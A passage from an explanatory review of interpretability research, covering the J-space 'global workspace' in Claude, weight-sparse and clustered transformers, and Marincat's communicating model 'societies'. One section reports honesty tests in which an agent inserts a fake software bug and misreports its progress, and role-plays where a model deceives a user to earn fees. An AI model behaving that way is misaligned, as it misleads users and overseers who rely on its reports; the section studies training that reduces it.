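A large output could come from a few neurons that respond very strongly, so the researchers also tested each neuron separately. For each one, they assembled a pool of vectors, half of them J-lens vectors and half taken from the weights of neurons in adjacent layers, and found the vector closest to the neuron's own weights. A J-lens vector was the best match for about 15% of neurons in the early layers and 60–65% in the middle layers, which is modestly above the 50% expected by chance. By other counts, the reading connections are strongest soon after the J-space forms, and the writing connections are strongest in later layers.

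Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents from one token to another. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly they copy J-lens vectors and how well they keep those vectors distinct, then switched off the top 1%. At the worst-affected layers, a third of the 25 highest-ranked words dropped out of the readout, compared with 14% when they switched off random heads in the same layers. The model's predicted next token changed at only 5% of positions, against 2% for the random heads. But when the researchers added a word's vector to the prompt and asked the model to report any inserted thought, its success rate fell from 54% to 9%.

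Anthropic puts the difference in connections at about a hundredfold in some parts of the network. Another measure shows a tenfold difference and a third shows a modest lead for the J-space, so it is safer to say that it is unusually well connected than to give a single figure.

Part of this may follow from how the lens works. Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the paper and published their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one reply, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, point out that a lens built to find vectors that affect later outputs should find vectors with large effects inside the network, even if each one works by a different route. The paper compares the J-lens vectors with a rotated copy of them that keeps the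 angles between them. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the rotated vectors weren't selected for their effects. The country swaps are harder to explain this way, because a vector could have a large effect without giving the right capital, language and continent.

### What the network keeps out of it

Most of the information in the network is outside the J-space, which never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Typically about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but they represent fewer separate ideas. While the model reads a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them are in the readout at any moment across all layers, and one or two at any single layer. If the words are all animals, almost the whole list of 80 enters the readout within the first few items, including animals the model hasn't read yet. Together, these vectors represent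 the single idea of animals.

The format is also limited to the middle of the network, from about 38% to 92% of its depth. Before that the lens's readout is mostly noise, and after it the top word is usually just the next token. An experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change at the start of this range. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and gave the model the result as input. In the early layers the activation followed the mixture smoothly, but from about 38% of the depth it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. However, the early layers might still hold verbalisable content that the lens can't translate.

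The lens makes the format only partly readable. It has one vector per token, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that handles longer words by averaging activations over passages that lead up to them. They used it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the composer's nationality from Russian to German. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the variant sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. A list of words also doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts.

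They tested how much a reader can learn from such lists by giving them to an AI investigator, which had to judge 18 claims about what was happening inside Claude Opus 4.6 in six conversations. The same investigator also used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences but needs more compute. It did about equally well with the J-lens and the autoencoder in four conversations. In the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of ten with the J-lens, and 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder had an advantage because the reference answers came from earlier work with it, so the J-lens did fairly well for such a simple method.

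To test what the network can do without the format, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any word the model was about to write, so that they would not just be blocking the answer.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with J-space contents removed |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment or grammar | Almost unaffected |
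| Factual questions with a hidden middle step | Near zero with the heaviest removal |
| Analogies, simple ciphers, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets | Well below an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |
| School mathematics problems | Much less affected when the model writes out its steps than when it answers directly |

Writing out the steps presumably helps because the model can then read its intermediate results in its own text. Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing, but they can't predict which side a new task will fall on. For example, trivia and exam questions both test recall of facts, yet the removal hurt performance only on trivia, where the model had to produce the answer instead of choosing it.

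A model can also hold the same information both inside and outside the format. When it continues a text with fixed-width lines, it tracks the number of characters in the current line, but no numbers appear in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties there doesn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Even a perfect reading of the J-space would therefore have missed the count while the model was using it to break lines.

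After a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. A word's presence in the J-space therefore doesn't guarantee that the component performing the task reads it from there.

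### Training what the model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the same vectors it uses to speak, training it to say different things should also change how it reasons silently. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce the answers, they showed the same model twenty principles sampled from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs applying the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the answers, so the training never showed it how to continue the task.

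One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted a fake one, and the model had to write a progress report. The other used 100 short role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by overstating a legal risk to earn higher fees. Nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect during either test. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (fully honest) to 1.

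| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space before the model had written anything. The last two columns show the results after the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for such words (176 in the first test and 63 in the second). In the first test, the removal undid nearly all the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on those vectors. The second test is less clear because the removal made the trained model worse by 0.18 and the untrained model worse by 0.10, so only part of the damage was specific to the training.

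This method changes what the format carries without rewarding any particular behaviour in the task, but it doesn't change the format itself. The researchers measured which words became more active, not whether more of the network's information moved into the J-space or more components began to use it. Ruthenis asked for training that would do something like the latter, and it is an open question whether more training of this kind would.

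### Commentaries and a replication

The paper borrows the idea of a workspace from a theory about the brain, in which specialised processors share information by putting it where all the others can read it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the modern version of this theory, wrote another of the commentaries, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They stress that nothing in the architecture or the training explicitly called for such a format, and think it arose because it is useful for flexible planning. They also point out that the theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space is spread over the same units that carry everything else, a difference that matters for anyone hoping to isolate the J-space.

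Dehaene and Naccache suspected that the figure of 25 active concepts was inflated, and asked whether holding one thing in the workspace would interfere with holding another. The researchers then had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two things at once. Two unrelated concepts hardly interfered. A concept and a sum almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer to the sum reached the top five words in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This suggests that the components compete for limited space, at least during calculations.

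Butlin and colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but aren't yet convinced that they form a single system. Some might be accessible because arithmetic needs them and others because creative writing does, with little connection between the two groups. They find the evidence from the attention heads suggestive but inconclusive, because averages over many vectors could hide heads that copy only part of the J-space. The paper also provides no evidence that the rest of the network consists of separate, self-contained modules. When designers divide a network into modules with a shared workspace, they can list the parts that have to use the common format. Nobody has such a list for Claude, so it is hard to say what proportion of its components share the format.

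Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. Nanda reports that the core claims held up and finds the evidence for some kind of shared working memory overwhelming, but is less sure of the finer claims about its structure and whether they apply to other models. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden concept. On those prompts, the model may be combining something like "French" with something like "capital city" to get Paris directly, rather than taking two steps.

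The replication makes it unlikely that the format is peculiar to Claude. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and the interpretability site Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models, so others can test more open models. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space changes with model size or whether small models have one.

### Why components might agree on a code without a reward for it

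The J-space is already present in the pretrained model, before assistant training. Learning to predict text was therefore enough to produce it, even though no term in the loss required components to use the same code. This rules out the strongest version of the "no pressure" claim, that components' codes would match only if a designer made them match.

Nanda suggests how the agreement might come about. Almost any direction could stand for "basketball", as long as the circuits that write it and those that read it use the same one. Each training text uses only a few of these circuits and may push them towards a fairly arbitrary direction. Over many texts, these pushes tend to cancel out. But a model that has "basketball" in its activations often goes on to write the word, which has a fixed direction in the output table. Pushes towards that direction recur across texts and add up.

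This fits the algebra in the first section, where two components ended up with the same code only if the architecture tied both to the same thing. In a transformer, all layers share a residual stream that ends in one output table. Two components that communicate only with each other have no such tie, and Nanda expects concepts used this narrowly to stay out of the shared code. The character count that controls line breaks may be an example. This is still a hypothesis, since Gurnee and colleagues haven't traced when the J-space appears during pretraining or whether it grows out of the output directions.

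The paper says little about what happens inside the components. In the arithmetic problem, 21 appears in the J-space already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 has almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition seems to happen where the lens can't detect it. The paper does describe three small units from a simplified stand-in for an MLP block. One responds to the concept of water in several languages, together with common French words, and writes the beginning of "eau". The other two do the same for the French words for love and game.

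These three units look like copies of one design, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and the lens shows only what each one reads and writes. Ruthenis predicted that shards would have consistent outputs and ad hoc internals, and the results from Claude are compatible with this prediction.

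## Pressure towards sparse and separate circuits

Claude's J-space arose without being rewarded, and it covers only the messages between components. A designer who wants more regularity could start with a general pressure for simplicity, pushing the network to use few connections or to keep them within separate groups, and let training determine the format. This doesn't require restricting the network to operations people can read.

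A circuit is the set of parts in a network that together perform one task. Pressure towards sparse and separate circuits might produce circuits that are each easy to read but have nothing in common. The size of the circuits therefore matters, but so does whether understanding one makes the next easier to understand.

### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each step of gradient descent, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and shrinks steadily over roughly the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return, because the program still computes its gradient and the next step may make it large enough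 to keep. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The sum-and-difference code from the first section shows why this might help. To send a and b separately, a sending component that receives both needs two nonzero weights, and the reading component needs two more. To send a + b and a − b, each component needs four. Unlike weight decay, a limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore favours the code in which each number in the message represents one quantity. The limit still allows reordering, so two separate pairs of components can put the same quantity in different positions.

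### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quote to close a string. To find the circuit for a task, they put an on/off switch on every node. A node is a neuron; one number in an attention head's queries, keys or values; or a point where a layer reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input.

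Gradient descent then sets the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. This is called pruning. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes.

To compare sparse models with ordinary (dense) ones, researchers pruned one of each that predicted Python code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the model depends on them.

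### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An opening bracket and the quote after it form one token. An early MLP block turns this token's embedding into two numbers in the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where a string opens. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so it matches the key at the opening quote, and the head copies the value from there. This value makes the model write a double quote if it is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

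Gao and colleagues studied a second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. From this they predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit is readable.

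The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. They didn't measure whether the third took less time than the first. Two of the circuits share a pattern in which an attention head finds a marked token and copies something from it. The circuit for closing strings does this once, and the one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string does it twice. Someone who had decoded one would probably recognise the pattern in the other. But attention heads in any transformer are well suited to this job, so sparse training may contribute little to the similarity.

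### Whether a part keeps its meaning in the next circuit

The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 presumably serve other tasks. Understanding a component's role in this circuit will help explain those tasks only if the component means the same thing in them. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the nodes have a single meaning across all the training text.

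Pruning can also mislead a reader about what a node means. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", had about ten. In another circuit, one node responded to female names after pruning, but to male names in the full model.

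Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite genders, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time. Those circuits had probably learned to pick the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which isn't how the full model works.

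Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori had changed the method to set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have caused some of the trouble. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by testing single weights on all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passes if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply undoes at most 25%.

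| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model of general text | 0.4% |

A person needs to decode such a weight only once, even if it appears in other circuits. This is the best evidence that sparse training could make later circuits easier to understand, but it is indirect. Most of the nonzero weights have no such rule, and a person can know when a weight matters without knowing what it does.

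*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much circuits reuse components. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to write steps of short logical proofs, some needing one rule and others combining several. In the models that improved most on the combined proofs, 66% or 84% of the components in the circuits for those proofs, depending on the training data, had already appeared in the circuits for single rules. Someone who had decoded the single-rule circuits would therefore already have seen most of the components in the combined ones.

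However, these figures average over dense and sparse models, so they don't show whether sparsity increases reuse. Models that did badly on the combined proofs had even higher overlap, at about 95% or more, so high overlap alone doesn't show that a network is well organised. Sheng and Fu also didn't time anyone reading a second circuit, which would be needed to measure how much time this overlap saves a reader.

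### The price, and the link to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because AI chips are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as a challenge.

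Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP block, of which only eight could be active at a time. A language model described a sample of neurons and used its descriptions to guess when they would be active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. They estimate that cutting active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, but that is little evidence that the same neurons will be useful for understanding another.

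The inefficiency of sparse models would matter less if researchers could use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a pair of bridges at every layer to translate between the two. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same result. They then changed the number that represents quote type in the sparse model from its value for double quotes to its value for single quotes, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit had a weaker effect in a task about when a line of code ends in a colon.

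These edits suggest that the two models' messages can be translated at the points where the researchers made the edits. They don't show that the dense model computes its messages in the same way. Without bridges, there is little reason to expect a close match. Sheng and Fu compared circuits in dense models with circuits in models where 75% of the weights are zero. They grouped the connections by layer and type and found an overlap of 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random selection.

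### Dividing a layer into clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, penalised connections between groups of neurons instead of limiting their total number. They divided a layer's inputs and outputs into four arbitrary groups each and paired them to form four clusters. Clusterability is the share of the squared weights that lies inside the clusters:

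C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose a layer has two clusters, each with one input and one output. If the two weights inside the clusters are 3 and the two weights between clusters are 1, C is 18/20, or 0.9. If all four weights are equal, C is 0.5. The clusterability loss is the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly the loss rewards separation.

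Ordinary training produces little separation. In a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10, an algorithm searching for two good clusters reached a C of only about 0.6. With the new loss, a one-layer transformer could separate its components completely and still solve modular addition. Golechha and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned the language models GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia, and Gemma on chemistry questions.

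The clustered networks did have smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the circuit for recognising a category contained 61% more weights on average in the ordinary network than in the clustered one, and the results for digits were similar. The loss can't have shrunk the circuits just by removing the connections between clusters, which made up only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights. The researchers didn't measure circuit sizes in the language models because their pruning method required too much computation.

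If each cluster did a different job, a person could label the clusters and go straight to the relevant one. Golechha and colleagues tested for this by switching clusters off one at a time and by running networks with only one cluster active. In a CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in the ordinary network specialised in categories too. In Gemma, hardly any cluster specialised in a type of chemistry question, with or without clustering, and the clustered model performed worse. Clustering did reduce the number of GPT-2 clusters that could make a given prediction alone, from often three or four to usually one or two, but this doesn't show what each cluster does.

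Golechha and colleagues didn't test whether understanding one cluster helps with the next, and their loss gives no reason to expect it would. Like weight decay, the loss doesn't penalize rotating the code inside a cluster of a linear layer, no matter how much the clusters' codes then differ. Separation could even create more work for a reader, because two clusters that need the same intermediate result but can't exchange it must each compute it.

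### Goals that vary but share subgoals

An older result suggests that modules can arise without any penalty on connections. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits and small neural networks. As the post *Evolution of Modularity* explains, a fixed goal produced tangled circuits. With "modularly varying goals", which changed every 20 generations but kept most of their subgoals, the circuits became modular and reached a given performance much faster.

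For example, a network might have to detect whether a tiny image has a pattern on both the left and the right. Later the goal changes to detecting a pattern on at least one side. A network with a separate detector for each side then needs only a few mutations, in the small part that combines their outputs. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, analysed this process in a model simple enough to solve exactly. According to the review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), modularity declines when the goals stop varying, and random changes of goal generally don't produce it.

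Someone who had decoded such a network for the first goal would have to reread only the combining part for the second. But nothing makes the two detectors alike, so understanding the left one might not help with the right one. These experiments measured modularity and the speed of evolution, but not how hard the networks were to understand.

Much of this may not carry over to gradient descent. Evolution relies on random mutations, most of which would damage a tangled network, so being able to adapt with a few changes is a large advantage. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together in a useful direction, which probably makes that advantage smaller. Language models also usually train on a fairly constant mixture of tasks, so a designer would have to vary the goals deliberately.

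The result may not be reliable even for evolved networks. A later attempt to repeat the neural-network experiment, with a simpler way of choosing parents, produced tangled networks whether or not the goal changed. The experimenters suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks tuned to that one switch. They proposed drawing each new goal, without repeats, from a large set of goals that share the same subgoals.

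## Language-model cells that must tell each other what they know

The methods in the previous section restrict the connections between components, but not what the remaining connections carry. A designer can also restrict the input each component receives, so that the components can solve a task only by sharing information. Narcis Marincat trained small groups of language-model components this way in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), then tested whether separately trained groups had arrived at the same code in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026). Marincat, an independent researcher, worked alone with help from generative AI, on one small model and one kind of arithmetic.

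### Four cells and their packets

Marincat calls each group a society and its members cells. The four cells are four successive runs of one language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose half a billion weights stay frozen. Training adjusts a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a much smaller set of weights added to the model's attention heads. The adapter changes each large matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. An 896-by-896 matrix has 802,816 entries, while an 896-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-896 matrix have 14,336 in total. All four cells use the same LoRA, so by design they have the same internal structure and differ only in their input.

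The cells communicate through packets, each made of two vectors of 896 numbers. A trained matrix called the reader turns the incoming packet into two extra "words" of input. Another, the writer, turns the model's output at those two places into a change to the packet:

outgoing packet = normalise(incoming packet + 0.05 × change)

Normalising rescales each vector to a standard length. After the last cell, a third matrix, called the mouth, converts the final packet into one of 17 possible answers.

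The task is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 16, which wrap around at 17 as hours do on a clock. Each problem gives a starting value and up to three operations, drawn from a set of twelve and described in English. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026), a larger follow-up to the first study, gives an example that starts at 2.

| Cell | Its part of the problem | Calculation | Running value |
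|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start at 2 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 5x + 6 | 5 × 2 + 6 = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 5x + 6 | 5 × 16 + 6 = 86, which is 5 × 17 + 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3x + 12 | 3 × 1 + 12 = 15 | 15 |

The last column shows how a person would solve the problem. Training rewards only the right final answer, so nothing in the loss requires the second packet to stand for 16 or the third for 1.

### Why hiding evidence favours a consistent code

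Suppose each cell can read only its own part of the problem, the general question, and the incoming packet. Cell 3 needs the running value, 16, but not whether it came from 2 through 5x + 6 or from 7 through 3x + 12. There are 204 combinations of a starting value and a first operation, but only 17 running values. If every history that leads to 16 produces the same packet, cell 3 can learn one rule for all of them. Otherwise it has to learn the same rule many times, and it may fail on a history that wasn't in its training data.

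If every cell can read the whole problem, the society can memorise the answers to complete programs. This is easier to learn, but it works only on the training data.

In the first study, Marincat trained ten pairs of societies. The two societies in each pair started with the same weights and saw the same examples in the same order, but in one of them each cell could read only its own part. On new programs with three operations, the restricted societies had accuracies between 0.58 and 0.93. Nine of the unrestricted ones scored between 0.06 and 0.10, where guessing gives 0.06, and the tenth scored 0.84. Those nine had learned the two-operation training programs perfectly, so they had evidently memorised them.

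To find out what the packets meant, Marincat moved them between problems. In the example above, cell 3 receives a packet for 16. If we replace it with one from a problem that starts at 7 and applies 3x + 12, the answer should still be 15. If we replace it with a packet for 2, the answer should become 9, because 5 × 2 + 6 = 16 and 3 × 16 + 12 = 60, which wraps around to 9.

Marincat tested six of the restricted societies on problems they had answered correctly. Packets with the same value preserved the answer with an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00, and packets with a different value produced the predicted new answer with 0.74 to 1.00 accuracy. In the one successful unrestricted society, same-value packets preserved the answer in only 0.12 to 0.25 of cases. That society's accuracy fell to chance without its packets, so it did use them, but their meaning depended on the problem they came from.

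The first study narrowly failed the test that Marincat had set for it in advance, because the restricted societies' median accuracy on three-operation programs was 0.6988 and the test required 0.70. The follow-up trained sixty societies on a fresh set of operations and passed clearly. The median for restricted societies was 1.000, and in all 18 that Marincat tested with transplants, both kinds of replacement worked every time. None of the 24 societies that could read everything did well on both two- and three-operation programs. (Marincat had planned to evaluate nothing until all sixty had finished training, and didn't keep to this, but reports no change to the design as a result.)

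It is less clear which part of the restriction matters. Hiding the rest of the problem from a cell also identifies the operation it should perform. In an unrestricted society, cells 2 to 4 have the same weights and read the same text, so only their incoming packets differ. They may have to use the packets to track which cell's turn it is, and that alone could produce a code that depends on context.

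The follow-up tried to separate the two explanations by labelling each part of the problem "mine" or "other", but the unrestricted societies didn't learn to follow the labels. In a further condition, irrelevant text of the same length replaced the other cells' parts, and seven of twelve societies generalised. This suggests that access to the other parts does harm. But a cell could also have recognised its own part as the only text about arithmetic, so the question remains open.

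Research on how people communicate independently supports the general idea. Winters, Kirby and Smith (2018), in *Contextual predictability shapes signal autonomy*, give the example of a speaker who wants to pick out a blue square. If the speaker can see that the only other object is a blue circle, "the square" is enough, and if it is a red square, "the blue one" is enough. A speaker who can't see the other object has to say "the blue square", which works in both cases. In their experiment, people communicated in an artificial language, and senders who couldn't rely on the context favoured self-sufficient signals like this.

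Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues (2026) found the same with neural networks in *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization*. They scored how closely messages and concepts matched one to one, where 1 is a perfect match. Speakers that couldn't see the listener's context averaged 0.81 to 0.87 across six datasets, against 0.51 to 0.59 for speakers that could. However, the speakers that could see the context used shorter messages and were understood more often. A self-sufficient code therefore has drawbacks, which don't show up in Marincat's task because the restriction there also prevents memorising.

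Splitting the evidence among senders can have a related effect. In Kaszyński (2026), *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, four senders each saw part of a video and described it to a receiver. In all 80 runs, they developed messages whose parts stood for separate properties of the scene. A single sender with the same number of possible messages did so in only 7 of 20 runs.

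### Thirty attempts to exchange packets

The six restricted societies in the first set of transplants use the same frozen language model and learned the same task, and in each of them a packet stands for the running value. In the second study, Marincat inserted packets from one society into another. Six societies form 30 ordered pairs of sender and recipient.

Two societies that had started training from the same random weights but had seen the examples in different orders read each other's packets correctly in every test. Another pair with shared starting weights came close to the 0.90 minimum that Marincat required, with a lowest score of 0.875 in one direction and 0.750 in the other. The remaining 26 directions connected societies with different starting weights, and all failed.

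Marincat then fitted adapters, which translate one society's packets into another's code. A flexible adapter could learn a separate translation for each of the 17 values even if the two codes were organised quite differently. To rule this out, Marincat fitted the adapters on nine values and tested them on the other eight, using different programs and wording. The table gives the accuracy on unseen values for the 26 directions.

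| Adapter | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.000–0.250 |
| Orthogonal (rotations and reflections) | 0.356 | 0.025–0.700 |
| Linear | 0.199 | 0.000–0.425 |
| Small neural network | 0.103 | 0.000–0.325 |

The two more flexible adapters did worse than the orthogonal one, probably because they fitted the nine values too closely.

A shuffled control tests whether a recipient can get the right answer without using the packet. Marincat inserted packets for the wrong values and checked whether the recipient still gave the answer for the correct value. In the fully interchangeable pair of societies it never did, so those societies were using each other's packets.

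The adapters' failure is weaker evidence against translation than it looks. If each value has its own unrelated direction in a packet, nine examples don't determine the directions of the other eight, even if one society's code is an exact rotation of the other's. Similarly, knowing the Finnish words for nine animals doesn't let someone work out the words for eight others. For the nine values it had learned, the orthogonal adapter averaged 0.998 accuracy at points in the relay that Marincat had left out of the fitting. Marincat claims only that none of these adapters achieved translation, not that translation is impossible.

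### Why each society has its own code

As in the first section, the loss doesn't determine which code a society uses. Any orthogonal matrix R can recode the packets without changing the loss, because the reader, writer and mouth are all matrices and can absorb R. Normalising doesn't interfere, since R preserves lengths.

Within a society, though, R has to be the same at every interface in the relay. The cells share one reader and one writer, and each packet carries over part of the one before, so we can't recode one interface and leave the next unchanged. No such constraint links two societies, so pressure to communicate can produce a consistent code within one society without producing the same code in another. Someone who had catalogued the 17 packets of one society would have to start again with another, unless the two codes happened to match or a good adapter was available.

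Shared starting weights seem to help, but the evidence comes from two pairs of societies, only one of which was fully interchangeable. Shared starting weights also aren't enough when the cells can see different things. In the follow-up, Marincat compared twelve restricted societies with unrestricted ones that had the same starting weights and training problems. In eleven of these pairs, no interface met the standard for exchanging packets in both directions.

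In other experiments, too, separate training runs produced different codes. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) studied messages that agents learned to use for steering a vehicle to a goal. A decoder fitted to the messages from one run did no better than chance on messages from other runs, even after the researchers aligned the codes.

The role of starting weights varies more. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied a less direct kind of transfer. They gave a teacher model a preference for some animal, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student model on the lists. The student sometimes acquired the preference. Its preference rose above that of every comparison student in 47% of runs with Pythia models that shared starting weights but had seen their training data in different orders, and in 16% of runs with models that shared the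 order but not the starting weights.

In OLMo, another family of open models, sharing the starting weights helped no more than sharing the training text. There was also some transfer between models that shared neither. Part of the transfer didn't need a matching internal code, since in Pythia the frequencies of the numbers alone accounted for 40–92% of the effect between copies of the same model. Shared starting weights can thus make two networks more compatible, but other factors can too.

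### Keeping or resetting the communication parts

Marincat also tested whether a society could reuse its code on a new task with different operations and wording but the same 17 values. Marincat took the one successful unrestricted society from the first study and retrained it with each cell restricted to its own part. All three versions kept the trained LoRA and had 5,000 training steps, a quarter of the original number.

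| Reader, writer and mouth | Accuracy on new three-operation programs |
|---|---|
| Kept and frozen | 0.065 |
| Kept but trainable | 0.169 |
| Reset to random weights | 0.857 |

Having the old code was worse than having no code. Training could change the code in the second version, but didn't do so in 5,000 steps. The LoRA can't have been the obstacle, because the third version started from the same LoRA. However, these results come from one society and one run of each version, and the move from visible to hidden evidence may have made the old packets particularly unhelpful.

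Restricted societies didn't have this trouble, but they also gained little from their old code. Across two societies and two training sets for each, keeping the communication parts instead of resetting them changed final accuracy by between −0.042 and +0.025. A code for 17 values is quick to relearn, so an inherited code might help more in a richer task.

In the first study, two restricted societies learned the new operations while their reader, writer and mouth stayed frozen, reaching accuracies of 0.66 to 0.69. If the code also stayed the same, someone who had decoded it could keep reading the packets as the society learned new tasks. The accuracies alone don't show that it did, because the LoRA, which shapes what the writer receives, had changed. A designer might also be able to connect separate societies by giving them all the same frozen communication parts, but Marincat didn't test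 this.

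## Training networks to work with each other's parts

Marincat's societies developed private codes, and nothing in their training required one society to read another's packets. A designer could require this by swapping parts between networks during training. *Idea: Network modularity and interpretability by sexual reproduction*, a short proposal posted on the forum LessWrong by the user qbolec on 12 February 2023, suggests doing so.

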